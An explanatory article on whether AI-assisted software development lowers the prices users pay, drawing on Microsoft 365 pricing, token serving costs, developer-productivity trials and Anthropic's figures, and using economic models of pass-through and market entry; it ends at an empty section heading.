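# Does Cheaper Software Production Lower the Price Users Pay? Development Costs, Running Costs and Who Gains

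## What is the puzzle about software costs and prices?

Software has two kinds of cost. Development cost is what a company spends to write and release a program. Economists call this a fixed cost because it stays largely the same however many people use the program. Serving cost is what the company spends to run the program for one more user or one more task, which economists call a marginal cost. Many users have paid more for software in 2025 and 2026, even though AI systems that write code have made parts of development much cheaper. Thompson (2026), in *Would you like AI with that?*, quotes a buyer of business software who faced price increases of 20% or more at renewal and had to take AI features as part of the subscription.

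### One renewal

Microsoft 365, the suite of office programs that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes a good deal about both costs and prices. Businesses rent the suite by the seat, which is a subscription licence for one named user.

Software output has gone up. In December 2025 Microsoft counted more than 1,100 features released in a year across Microsoft 365 and some related products. On its earnings call the following April, Microsoft (2026) reported 625 updates in a year to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, which was 50% more than before, even though the company's total headcount had fallen. Programmers also work differently now. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* that Microsoft's chief executive said the traditional code editor "kind of faded away" within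 about six months of the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for writing programs on instruction.

Microsoft announced a price rise along with those features in December. According to its price table for customers (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft 365 E3 went from $36 to $39 per user per month on 1 July 2026, and F1, a basic plan for frontline workers, went from $2.25 to $3. Existing customers pay the new price from their next renewal. A firm with 100 E3 seats therefore pays $3,900 a month instead of $3,600, and gets some extra AI and security features.

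Firms that want more than the basic AI features must pay extra for a full Copilot licence, whose price did not change in the July rise. Some newer tools, such as Copilot Cowork, which does office work that a user delegates to it, also carry a usage charge, which rises with the tokens, credits or tasks that the customer consumes. Microsoft plans to turn on usage billing by default for new small-business Copilot subscriptions bought through its resellers, but it has delayed the change to early 2027, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*. The default limit will be 4,000 credits per user per month, and resellers can set it to zero.

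This is somewhat less of a puzzle than it seems. The number of updates is a crude measure of development cost, because updates differ in size. Microsoft's operating expenses also rose by 9% in the quarter when it reported the 625 updates, partly because of spending on computing and talent for AI research. Writing code is also only one part of developing software. Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview that Constantin covers, reports Nadella's view that generating code is now extremely cheap and that verifying it has become the most expensive step.

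In its answers to customers' questions, Microsoft (2026) attributes the price increase to "the overall value delivered across the suite", not to its costs. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*, reports that officials also attributed it to AI capabilities such as Copilot Chat and to added security and management features. A seller that sets prices by value to the customer can raise them while its costs fall, as long as customers stay.

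### Why an AI feature costs something every time

Once a conventional program exists, another copy of it costs almost nothing. Editing a spreadsheet takes little computing power, and for decades better hardware made that power cheaper each year. A software company could therefore spend heavily on development, charge everyone a flat fee, and not worry much about how often each customer used the program.

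AI features work differently because answering each request occupies expensive chips for as long as it takes. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, while making the model is called training. The language model behind an AI feature reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words, and model developers bill by the token. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 2,048 tokens for 1,500 English words.

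A one-line question can easily use thousands of tokens, because the user's words are often a small part of what the model processes. Storment explains that the input to a single request can also contain standing instructions, retrieved documents, descriptions of the tools available to the model, and the conversation so far. The output can include a long chain of reasoning as well as the answer, and failed attempts also use tokens.

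Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by calling a model repeatedly, multiply token use further. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "It's one human invoking programs that invoke lots more programs." Storment estimates that agents and models that reason at length use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as the equivalent chat.

By June 2026 Nadella was drawing the commercial conclusion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said that "there is real marginal cost to software" and that agents were what had made him see it. While a human being sat at the keyboard, he could still imagine better hardware absorbing the cost, but a thousand agents working around the clock are another matter. Microsoft's accounts point the same way. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct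 cost of supplying the product, slipped to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft put this down to AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products. (The figure mixes the cost of new data centres with the cost of individual requests, so it doesn't isolate serving cost.)

Nadella expects per-seat pricing to continue alongside usage charges. He says a seat entitles the customer to a certain amount of usage, which customers like because they can budget for it, and usage beyond that is metered.

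### Five things that people call "the price"

Public argument about whether AI makes software cheaper tends to run together five quantities, and they can move in different directions.

The list price is the published price of a plan or of a million tokens, but many customers pay less. Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's licensing, reports that many customers get 20 to 40% off, and so pay $18 to $24.

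The effective price is the average amount buyers pay per token after accounting for discounts, caching (a lower rate for text that the model has already processed) and their choice of models. It can change even when list prices don't change. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A request with 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 2 cents plus 3 cents, so the effective price is $10 per million tokens. If the same 5,000 tokens were half input and half output, the request would cost 8.75 cents and the effective price would be $17.50 per million.

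Cost per task is the price per token multiplied by the tokens needed to finish a piece of work. The total bill then adds up all the tasks and the subscriptions:

bill = subscription fees + (tasks × tokens per task × price per token)

This equation is true by definition as long as the price in it is the effective price. If a seat includes a usage allowance, only usage beyond that allowance belongs in the bracket. The bill excludes the customer's own spending, such as on staff who check the results.

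A hypothetical firm pays for ten software seats. Between the two years compared, the price per token halves, the price per seat rises by 10%, and the staff switch from asking a chatbot questions to giving work to an agent that uses ten times as many tokens per task.

| Per month | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription fees (10 seats) | $200 | $220 |
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 50,000 |
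| Effective price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Cost per task | 5 cents | 25 cents |
| Usage charge | $50 | $250 |
| Total bill | $250 | $470 |

The developer's token price has fallen by 50%, but the firm's bill has risen by 88%. Most of the increase comes from the greater number of tokens used per task, and the higher seat price accounts for only $20 of it. If the staff had kept to the chatbot, the usage charge would have dropped to $25 and the bill to $245, slightly less than in the first year despite the higher seat price. The token price alone therefore doesn't determine whether the bill rises or falls.

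A task that an agent finishes may be worth far more than a chatbot's answer, and then it is misleading to treat the two as the same product at 5 and 25 cents. The fifth quantity, the price adjusted for quality, accounts for this difference. Statisticians adjust for quality by correcting a price index for improvements in the product.

*AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up*, by the industry analyst Josh Bersin, compares the original IBM PC, at around $5,700 in today's money, with the computing that a person buys now, at perhaps $3,500, and calls this "not exactly a huge drop in price". But the original IBM PC had no hard disk, and the drop in price per unit of anything a computer can do is enormous. A price index that ignored these improvements would miss most of what happened to computer prices.

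The correction is difficult because improvements are worth different amounts to different people. An E3 customer who would happily have paid $3 a month for the new features has seen no real price increase, while one who never uses them has seen an increase of 8%. Another buyer in Thompson's article said "it screams like a repackage" of an upgrade sold on its expanded capability.

### What people expect to happen

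Bersin, writing in May 2026, expects prices to rise steeply because AI is so expensive to supply. He estimates that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching a trillion dollars a year, and that the industry would need at least a trillion dollars of new revenue annually to earn a 15% return on it over five years. Total spending on enterprise software is about $1.2 trillion. He concludes that someone will have to pay roughly twice as much for software, or advertising will have to double.

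This shows what investors need, not what customers will pay. If the industry has built too much, prices can stay low and investors can lose their money. Bersin thinks today's valuations and unlimited funding are highly likely to collapse at some point. Revenue could also grow through higher volume or by displacing spending on consultants and outsourcing, which he also expects.

The case for rising prices seems stronger when it is based on serving cost. A vendor that loses money on each additional task has a reason to charge for it, whatever its investors hoped for. Storment argues that developers of frontier models (the most capable and usually most expensive models on sale at a given time) had been pricing below cost to win customers, and that this phase is ending. How much this affects buyers depends on pass-through, the share of a change in a seller's cost that appears in the buyer's price.

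Others expect prices to fall because software and models are becoming interchangeable. If AI lets anyone produce a passable rival to an established program, the established vendor can't charge much of a premium. The newsletter Enterprise AI Trends describes this view but rejects it, pointing to software companies that kept raising prices through 2024 and into 2025, often by bundling in AI. Even so, it calls the period a temporary windfall.

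The case looks better for models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so many companies can run it and compete on price. Software can also switch between models automatically. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that 90% of Copilot queries now go through a mode that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Nadella told Stratechery about an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes in which a model with 5 billion parameters did the job of one with 500 billion. Microsoft sells the switching, so it benefits if models look interchangeable, but other sellers are also acting as if customers have a choice. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Figma, Workday and Microsoft are among the companies offering discounts on AI products, and Palazzolo, in *It’s Contract Renewal Season,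 But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*, describes large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

Token prices rose to a peak in the first half of 2026 and then fell steeply. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that rents for the chips that run the models rose that year.

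A third possibility is that the list price barely changes and the gains arrive as better products. Microsoft 365 is a good precedent. Nadella says that Microsoft kept adding to it for more than a decade without raising prices, thanks to more efficient software and improving hardware. Neowin's *Microsoft announces major Microsoft 365 commercial price hike effective 2026* reports that the personal plan cost $69.99 a year in the United States for twelve years. The price rose to $99.99 in 2025. While it stayed flat, users gained consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it, a gain that doesn't appear in the list price.

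These expectations are largely about different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bersin is talking about total bills, the price war is about the effective price of a token, and the hope for better products is about the price adjusted for quality. In the invented firm above, the first two expectations come true in the same year, and whether the third does depends on what the agent's work is worth.

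## How much cheaper has AI made it to produce software?

Microsoft's 625 Copilot updates in a year suggest that AI has made software cheaper to write, but they don't show by how much. Measuring that requires comparing the same kind of work done with and without AI. Researchers have made several such comparisons, but models have improved so fast that most of the results are for tools few programmers would choose now.

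### Trials with and without AI

The best-known trial comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on mature projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

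Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and those tools. But the sample is small, the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and people who know a project that well probably have the least to gain from AI help. The finding that is still the most useful is how badly the developers judged their own speed, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

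Earlier experiments mostly used short exercises. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, lists several. Peng and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. The bank ANZ ran a six-week experiment that comes closest to a field experiment inside a company, but its roughly 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, which resembles a programming test more than a bank's daily work. Another experiment on the list found an average speed-up of 21%, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the programmers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. All of these experiments predate the coding agents of 2026.

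METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but warned in February 2026 that its data were unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others joined but held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. If the people and tasks that gain most from AI drop out, the measured gain will be too small.

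The results tentatively pointed to a modest speed-up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate rules out a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. In a passage quoted by Birchtree, a technology blog, METR says that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

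The trial that found a 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a guide to current tools. No trial of the same quality has replaced it, and a new one will be hard to run while programmers refuse to be in the group that works without AI.

### What Anthropic reports about its own code

At the AI developer Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's autumn filing to sell shares to the public. The average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the 2 November version of its preliminary prospectus.

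Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the multiple one quarter earlier, in the second quarter of 2026, at 8 for the typical engineer. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code in May. The two multiples may not measure the same thing, since one describes code merged by a typical engineer and the other an average volume of contributions. Even so, output by this measure rose sharply within months.

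The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its products and systems, but closer to 90% if the count included scripts run once and thrown away. The Decoder reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's leadership put the broader share above 90%, when the narrower one was above 80%. Google's published share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to TechSpot.

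None of these numbers measures cost. Even if AI writes 90% of a company's code, people still decide what to build, direct the agents and check the results, and the company pays for the tokens. AI also writes some code that nobody would have written by hand.

Lines of code are an especially poor measure of productivity because a longer program isn't worth more than a shorter one that does the same job, and it may well cost more to maintain. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 100 clear ones improves the product but contributes less code than a colleague who adds 500 lines of clutter. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

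Counting finished changes gives a much smaller increase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from early 2026, reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as they adopted Claude Code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a reviewer can accept into the main code. Pull requests vary in size too, and Anthropic calls them an incomplete measure.

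### From lines of code to useful output

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about the output of Anthropic's researchers. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and designing experiments, and that AI speeds up only the code:

output multiple = (code multiple)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

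If developers produce eight times as much code and coding takes half of their working time, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Output grows much less than code because each extra piece of code is worth less when the other half of the work hasn't sped up.

This result barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, so that more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would move their time away from coding. For total code to rise eightfold, AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time this frees would make researchers 2.75 times as productive overall. If the two are close substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so each hour of coding would need to be only about 4 times as productive for the same eightfold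 rise. Their output would then rise about threefold.

The quality of the code affects the answer more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the output multiple to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write things of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of a project's task dependencies and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. After weighing all this, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

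The simple formula turns the newer figure of 45 into an output multiple of 6.7, but unlike the result at 8, this one isn't stable. Under the same assumptions, Kwa's more general model gives anything from 3.7 to 12, depending on how well code substitutes for other work.

Staff estimates are similar. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial is a good reason to agree.

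A research programme speeds up by less than its staff's output rises. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed Anthropic's report in November 2026 and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. AI research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which multiplying labour by 2.8 without adding computing power makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

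If workers produced 2.5 times as much, the labour cost of a given piece of work would fall by 60%, before paying for the AI. But Anthropic is a favourable case because it makes the models, uses the best of them before its customers can, and employs people who are unusually good at working with them. An insurer with 30-year-old programs should expect a smaller gain.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

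The maintainers responsible for a project's code may reject a change that passes its tests because it breaks something the tests don't cover, doesn't follow the project's conventions or is too hard to read. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The agents that wrote those changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human developer would.

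In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark based on the maintainer's decision. Their employer, Cognition, sells coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the second version. The agent receives a real open-source project and one issue, which it must fix without human help. Hidden tests check the fix, which is also graded on criteria written by the project's maintainers. These criteria cover whether the code works, whether it leaves existing functions intact, and whether it meets standards for style and project conventions.

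Cognition released a newer version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. So even the strongest model on general sale falls well short of a maintainer's standard on many of these tasks.

Most programming is more routine than the hard problems in FrontierCode, so its results don't show that companies throw away half of what AI writes. In ordinary use, developers also send unsatisfactory changes back with comments and get better ones. But writing those comments takes skilled people's time, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

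### One release for $149.25

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, maintains sqlite-utils, a free tool for handling SQLite databases. In June 2026 he published a release candidate of version 4.0, a version for people to test before the final release. *sqlite-utils 4.0rc2, mostly written by Claude Fable (for about $149.25)* (Willison, 2026) is an unusually complete account of how he produced the next release candidate.

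He started by asking Claude Fable 5, from his phone, for a final review before the stable release. The model listed five problems it classed as serious enough to block the release. The worst was that a function for deleting records never saved the deletion permanently and left the database connection in a state where later changes could be lost when the connection closed.

Willison then worked through the list with the model, using 37 prompts. This produced 34 sets of changes across 30 files, adding 1,321 lines and removing 190. The agent sometimes needed 10 to 15 minutes for a task, so he went to a Fourth of July parade and occasionally sent the next instruction from his phone.

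Willison did the final review himself on a laptop. While reading the new documentation, he came across a mention of a recent Python setting he hadn't considered. Almost all the tests failed with that setting on, so he used the model to change the tool to handle it. He also had a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, review the work. It found two more problems, including a command that reported an error after it had already changed the database. A new session with Fable confirmed both, and Willison released the fix.

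Willison paid for this through a subscription, so $149.25 is an estimate of what the tokens would have cost at Anthropic's list prices. The main session accounts for $141.02, and the rest is from five smaller agents, four that reviewed code and one that counted his prompts. He thought afterwards that he should have given more of the work to cheaper models.

The sum leaves out his own time. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, an hour and a half of his attention would double the cost. The sum also leaves out what he already knew: which changes would break his users' programs, why he wanted to finish those changes before version 4.0, and whether the model's documentation was right. The cost table doesn't include the review by GPT-5.5 either.

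Willison's *sqlite-utils 4.0rc4* (2026) followed two days later, mainly to address another detailed review by Fable, and the final version came out the same day. Willison's *sqlite-utils 4.1.1* (2026), released five days after that, mainly fixed an edge case that Claude had found.

It's hard to say how much money he saved, because nobody knows what he would have done without AI. He might have spent several days finding the same bugs, or he might have released version 4.0 with the deletion bug and fixed it later. In the second case, the $149.25 bought a better product but saved little. For a company, only the first case looks like a fall in development cost.

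### How much of a vendor's cost is affected

Writing code is only part of what a software company pays for. The table shows the main costs of three companies as shares of revenue, taken from their annual reports for the years to June 2025 (Microsoft), January 2025 (Salesforce) and November 2024 (Adobe). Salesforce sells programs for managing customers, and Adobe sells design and document software.

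| Share of revenue | Microsoft | Salesforce | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Sales and marketing | 9% | 35% | 27% |
| Cost of revenue, including hosting and support | 31% | 23% | 11% |
| General administration | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Microsoft's cost of revenue is high partly because it also runs a large cloud business and sells devices. Salesforce and Adobe spend considerably more on selling their software than on developing it.

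The possible saving is the product of three numbers:

saving = development share × coding share × cut in coding cost

If development is 20% of revenue, coding is half of development, and AI halves the cost of coding, the saving is 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5% of revenue. The same assumptions about coding give savings of about 3% of revenue for Microsoft, 3.5% for Salesforce and 4.5% for Adobe. For a Microsoft 365 E3 seat at $39 a month, 5% is $1.95, less than the $3 price increase of July 2026.

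The coding share is the shakiest of the three numbers. Kwa also uses 50%, as roughly the median of what people find reasonable for AI researchers, and admits to substantial uncertainty about it. Research and development budgets also pay for designers, product managers and testers, so a large vendor's share could be lower. But even if coding became free, the saving in this example would be 10% of revenue. To save more, AI would have to make the rest of development cheaper, or sales and support. (A new company with few salespeople spends relatively more on development, so AI may cut its costs by a larger fraction.)

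A saving of 5% also assumes that the vendor builds the same software as before and spends less. It could instead keep its programmers and build more. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic didn't save four years' salary, because this was the kind of work that people had been putting off.

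### Costs that can grow

Review is the most obvious cost that may rise. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, which fits Nadella's remark that verification is now the most expensive step. AI can do some of the checking, but Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

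Security could become more expensive for every vendor, even those that don't use AI to write code. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding vulnerabilities has become cheap, so people who can fix them quickly are now the scarce resource. Coding tools also give attackers a new way to break in. In October 2026, Cursor said that a maliciously modified version of the Claude Code extension was available, according to Europa Press.

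AI could increase or reduce the work of maintaining software. More code means more to understand and update, and even barely useful programs need upkeep if people come to rely on them. But AI is good at tedious repairs. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they are right, each line should take less work to maintain, although the number of lines is growing much faster than quality is improving.

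Developers also have to pay for the AI they use. Employers pay under $75 a month on average for each business user of Claude who doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The tokens Willison used for one release candidate would have cost twice that.

A hypothetical vendor has revenue of $100 million and 100 developers. It spends $20 million on development, half of it on coding. If AI halves the coding cost, the gross saving is $5 million. If each developer uses $1,000 of tokens a month, the AI bill is $1.2 million a year. If extra review costs $1 million, and security and maintenance together cost $500,000, the net saving is $2.3 million, or 2.3% of revenue. At about $4,200 of tokens per developer per month, the AI bill alone would use up the $5 million.

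## When does a lower development cost reduce the price?

A vendor that saves $2.3 million a year on development doesn't have to lower its price. Whether it does depends on how its costs affect the price it chooses and whether cheaper development attracts rivals. Simple economic models cover both questions, and they are easiest to follow if the vendor starts with no rivals.

### One seller

A company sells the only program of its kind. The higher its price, the fewer people subscribe:

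Q = a − p

Here Q is the number of users in thousands, p is the price in dollars per year, and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each user costs c dollars a year to serve, and development costs F however many users there are. The company's profit, in thousands of dollars, is

profit = (p − c) × (a − p) − F

If the company raises its price slightly, it collects more from each of the a − p users who stay but loses the margin of p − c on each one who leaves. At the most profitable price the two effects balance, so a − p = p − c, and therefore

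p = (a + c) / 2

The development cost, F, does not affect the price, because the company pays it whatever price it picks. With a = 100 and c = 10, the price is $55 and 45,000 people subscribe. Charging $56 would bring in another $1 from each of about 45,000 users, but it would also drive away 1,000 users who each bring in $45 after serving costs, so profit would not rise. If F falls from $1.5 million to $0.5 million, the price stays at $55 and the owners gain $1 million. If instead the serving cost rises from $10 to $20 per user, the price rises to $60, so users pay half of the increase.

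Development cost does affect whether the company writes the program at all. At a price of $55, the company earns about $2 million a year above its serving costs, so it would not write the program if development cost $2.5 million a year. If AI cuts that cost to $1.5 million, the company writes the program and its users gain about $1 million a year in consumer surplus. A price index would probably miss this gain because a new program has no earlier price to compare with.

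Customers who can write software themselves also limit what a single seller can charge. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) compare the costs of buying and building in *The Customer Is the Builder*. A customer who buys pays for the subscription, integration, administration and the cost of being locked in. A customer who builds pays to write, check, host and maintain the program and to move to it, plus the expected cost of failures. AI lowers the cost of writing the program, but it is unclear whether it lowers the other costs. A firm with 100 users at $55 each per year spends $5,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of a programmer's time. The option to build should therefore limit prices first for large customers and for simple tools, such as one that merges PDF files.

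### How much of a rise in serving cost reaches users

The pass-through of one half comes from the straight-line demand curve. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, work out the rate for a wide range of markets. They describe it for a tax on each unit sold, which has the same effect as a rise in serving cost.

Under perfect competition, where many sellers offer the same product and none can influence the price, the rate is

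pass-through = 1 / (1 + elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If sellers can serve any number of extra users at the same cost per user, the elasticity of supply is infinite and pass-through is 100%. The price then equals the cost of serving a user, which leaves nothing to pay for development, so perfect competition can't literally describe software, though it is a useful benchmark.

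A single seller can pass on more than 100%. Suppose that a 1% price rise always loses the company e% of its sales, whatever the starting price. The most profitable price is then

p = c × e / (e − 1)

With e = 3 the price is one and a half times the serving cost, so an extra $1 of cost adds $1.50 to the price. In the earlier case, with a straight-line demand curve, elasticity increases with the price, which discourages the seller from raising it further. Here elasticity stays the same as the price rises, because some users value the product far more than others do and keep buying.

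Nobody knows the shape of the demand curve for most software. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through will tend to be high for niche products, which are worth very different amounts to different people, and low for products that save everyone about the same amount. By that reasoning, the seller of a specialist design program would pass on more of its AI costs than the seller of a tool that saves every office worker an hour a week.

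Most software markets have a few sellers, and their pass-through rate often lies between the rates for a single seller and for perfect competition. In the standard model where n identical companies each decide how much to sell, a straight-line demand curve gives a rate of n/(n + 1), which is two thirds with two companies and four fifths with four.

Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, found that an extra $1 of cost per unit added $1 to the price of gasoline and food, even though a 10% rise in costs raised prices by less than 10%. The difference between dollars and percentages matters for software because prices are often far above serving costs. If a seat sells for $30 and costs $6 to serve, a 50% rise in the serving cost adds $3, and full pass-through raises the price by only 10%. Gasoline stations and food shops have close competitors, though,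 so this is weak evidence about a product like Microsoft 365.

Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that more competition can reduce pass-through if each additional unit costs a company even modestly more than the last. This could apply to AI features when chips are scarce and a growing vendor has to pay more for each additional batch of computing power.

Companies typically pass on less of a cost change that affects them alone than of one that affects the whole industry, according to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading. A vendor that negotiates an unusually cheap contract for computing power can therefore keep much of the saving. Pass-through rates multiply along a supply chain. If a cloud company and a model developer each pass on 80% of a cost increase and a software vendor passes on 50%, the user pays 0.8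 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%, of the original increase.

RBB Economics adds that companies may sometimes pass changes in fixed costs on to buyers too. In software, this can happen when a lower development cost allows more companies to enter the market.

### What happens when rivals can enter

Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods*, analyses a market in which users have different tastes. The market is usually drawn as a circle with a circumference of 1. Users are spread evenly around it by taste, and the competing products sit at equal distances from each other. A user whose taste lies at distance x from a product loses t × x dollars of value by using it, so t measures how strongly users prefer one product to another. For accounting programs, distance might reflect how much a program's design differs from the way a firm keeps its books.

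Each user buys one subscription. With n products, neighbours are 1/n apart. If one company charges p while its neighbours charge P, a user at distance x from that company is indifferent between it and the next one along when

p + t × x = P + t × (1/n − x)

The company wins the users on both sides up to this point. Its share of the market is therefore 2x, or

share = 1/n + (P − p)/t

Let f be one company's development cost divided by the number of users in the whole market. Profit per user in the market is then (p − c) × share − f. A price rise of $1 earns $1 from each of the company's users but loses it a fraction 1/t of the market, and each lost user was worth p − c. These balance when the share equals (p − c)/t. In equilibrium all companies charge the same price and have a share of 1/n, which gives

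p = c + t/n

The markup over serving cost is t/n. Strong preferences raise it and additional products lower it, while any change in serving cost that affects all the companies goes straight into the price. Development cost still isn't in the formula, but it determines how many companies the market can support. Each one earns t/n² − f per user in the market. New companies enter as long as this is positive, so entry stops when t/n² = f. Then

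n = √(t/f)  and  p = c + √(t × f)

Suppose a market has a million users, t = $40, c = $1 and each company spends $10 million a year on development, so f = $10. Two companies enter. Each charges $21 and serves half a million users, so its markup of $20 per user just covers its development spending.

Now AI cuts the development cost to $2.5 million, so f = $2.50. The market can support four companies, and the markup falls to $10. If serving still costs $1, the price drops from $21 to $11.

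The serving cost may rise above $1, however, if the program gains AI features. Malo and colleagues point out that a program written with AI doesn't have to use AI when it runs. So $1 might suit an ordinary program that AI helped to write, while the higher serving costs in the table might suit one with AI features.

| Development cost per user in the market (f) | Serving cost (c) | Companies | Markup | Price | Average loss from imperfect fit |
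|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | 2 | $20 | $21 | $5 |
| $2.50 | $1 | 4 | $10 | $11 | $2.50 |
| $2.50 | $8 | 4 | $10 | $18 | $2.50 |
| $2.50 | $11 | 4 | $10 | $21 | $2.50 |
| $2.50 | $15 | 4 | $10 | $25 | $2.50 |

The price falls only if the markup falls by more than the serving cost rises. In this market the markup falls by $10, so a serving cost of $11 leaves the price unchanged, and a higher serving cost raises it.

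The last column of the table shows a gain that isn't reflected in the price. With four products instead of two, the average user is half as far from the nearest one, which is worth $2.50 a year. At a serving cost of $11, users pay the same $21 as before but get a product that suits them better. On average, they are worse off only if the serving cost exceeds $13.50.

The markup varies with the square root of development cost, so that cost has to fall by three quarters to halve the markup. Each company then spends 75% less, but there are twice as many companies, so total development spending falls only by half, from $20 million to $10 million. Users pay for all of it through the markup. In *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, Barro (2024) extends the model to users who buy less when the price rises, and finds that free entry still generally produces more companies than would be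 best for society. An entrant takes part of its revenue from existing companies and has no reason to count that as a loss.

Cutting development costs by three quarters is also a lot to expect. Every part of development would have to become four times as productive, even before counting the cost of the AI. Anthropic's research staff estimated about that gain for themselves, but their estimate is probably a little too high.

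Smaller cuts may not lower the price, because the number of companies must be a whole number. If development cost only halves, to f = $5, the formula gives 2.8 companies. A third company would earn $4.44 per user in the market, less than the $5 it would have to spend, so it stays out. The price remains $21, and the two existing companies keep the entire saving. A third company would enter only if f fell below $4.44.

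### How well the assumptions fit software

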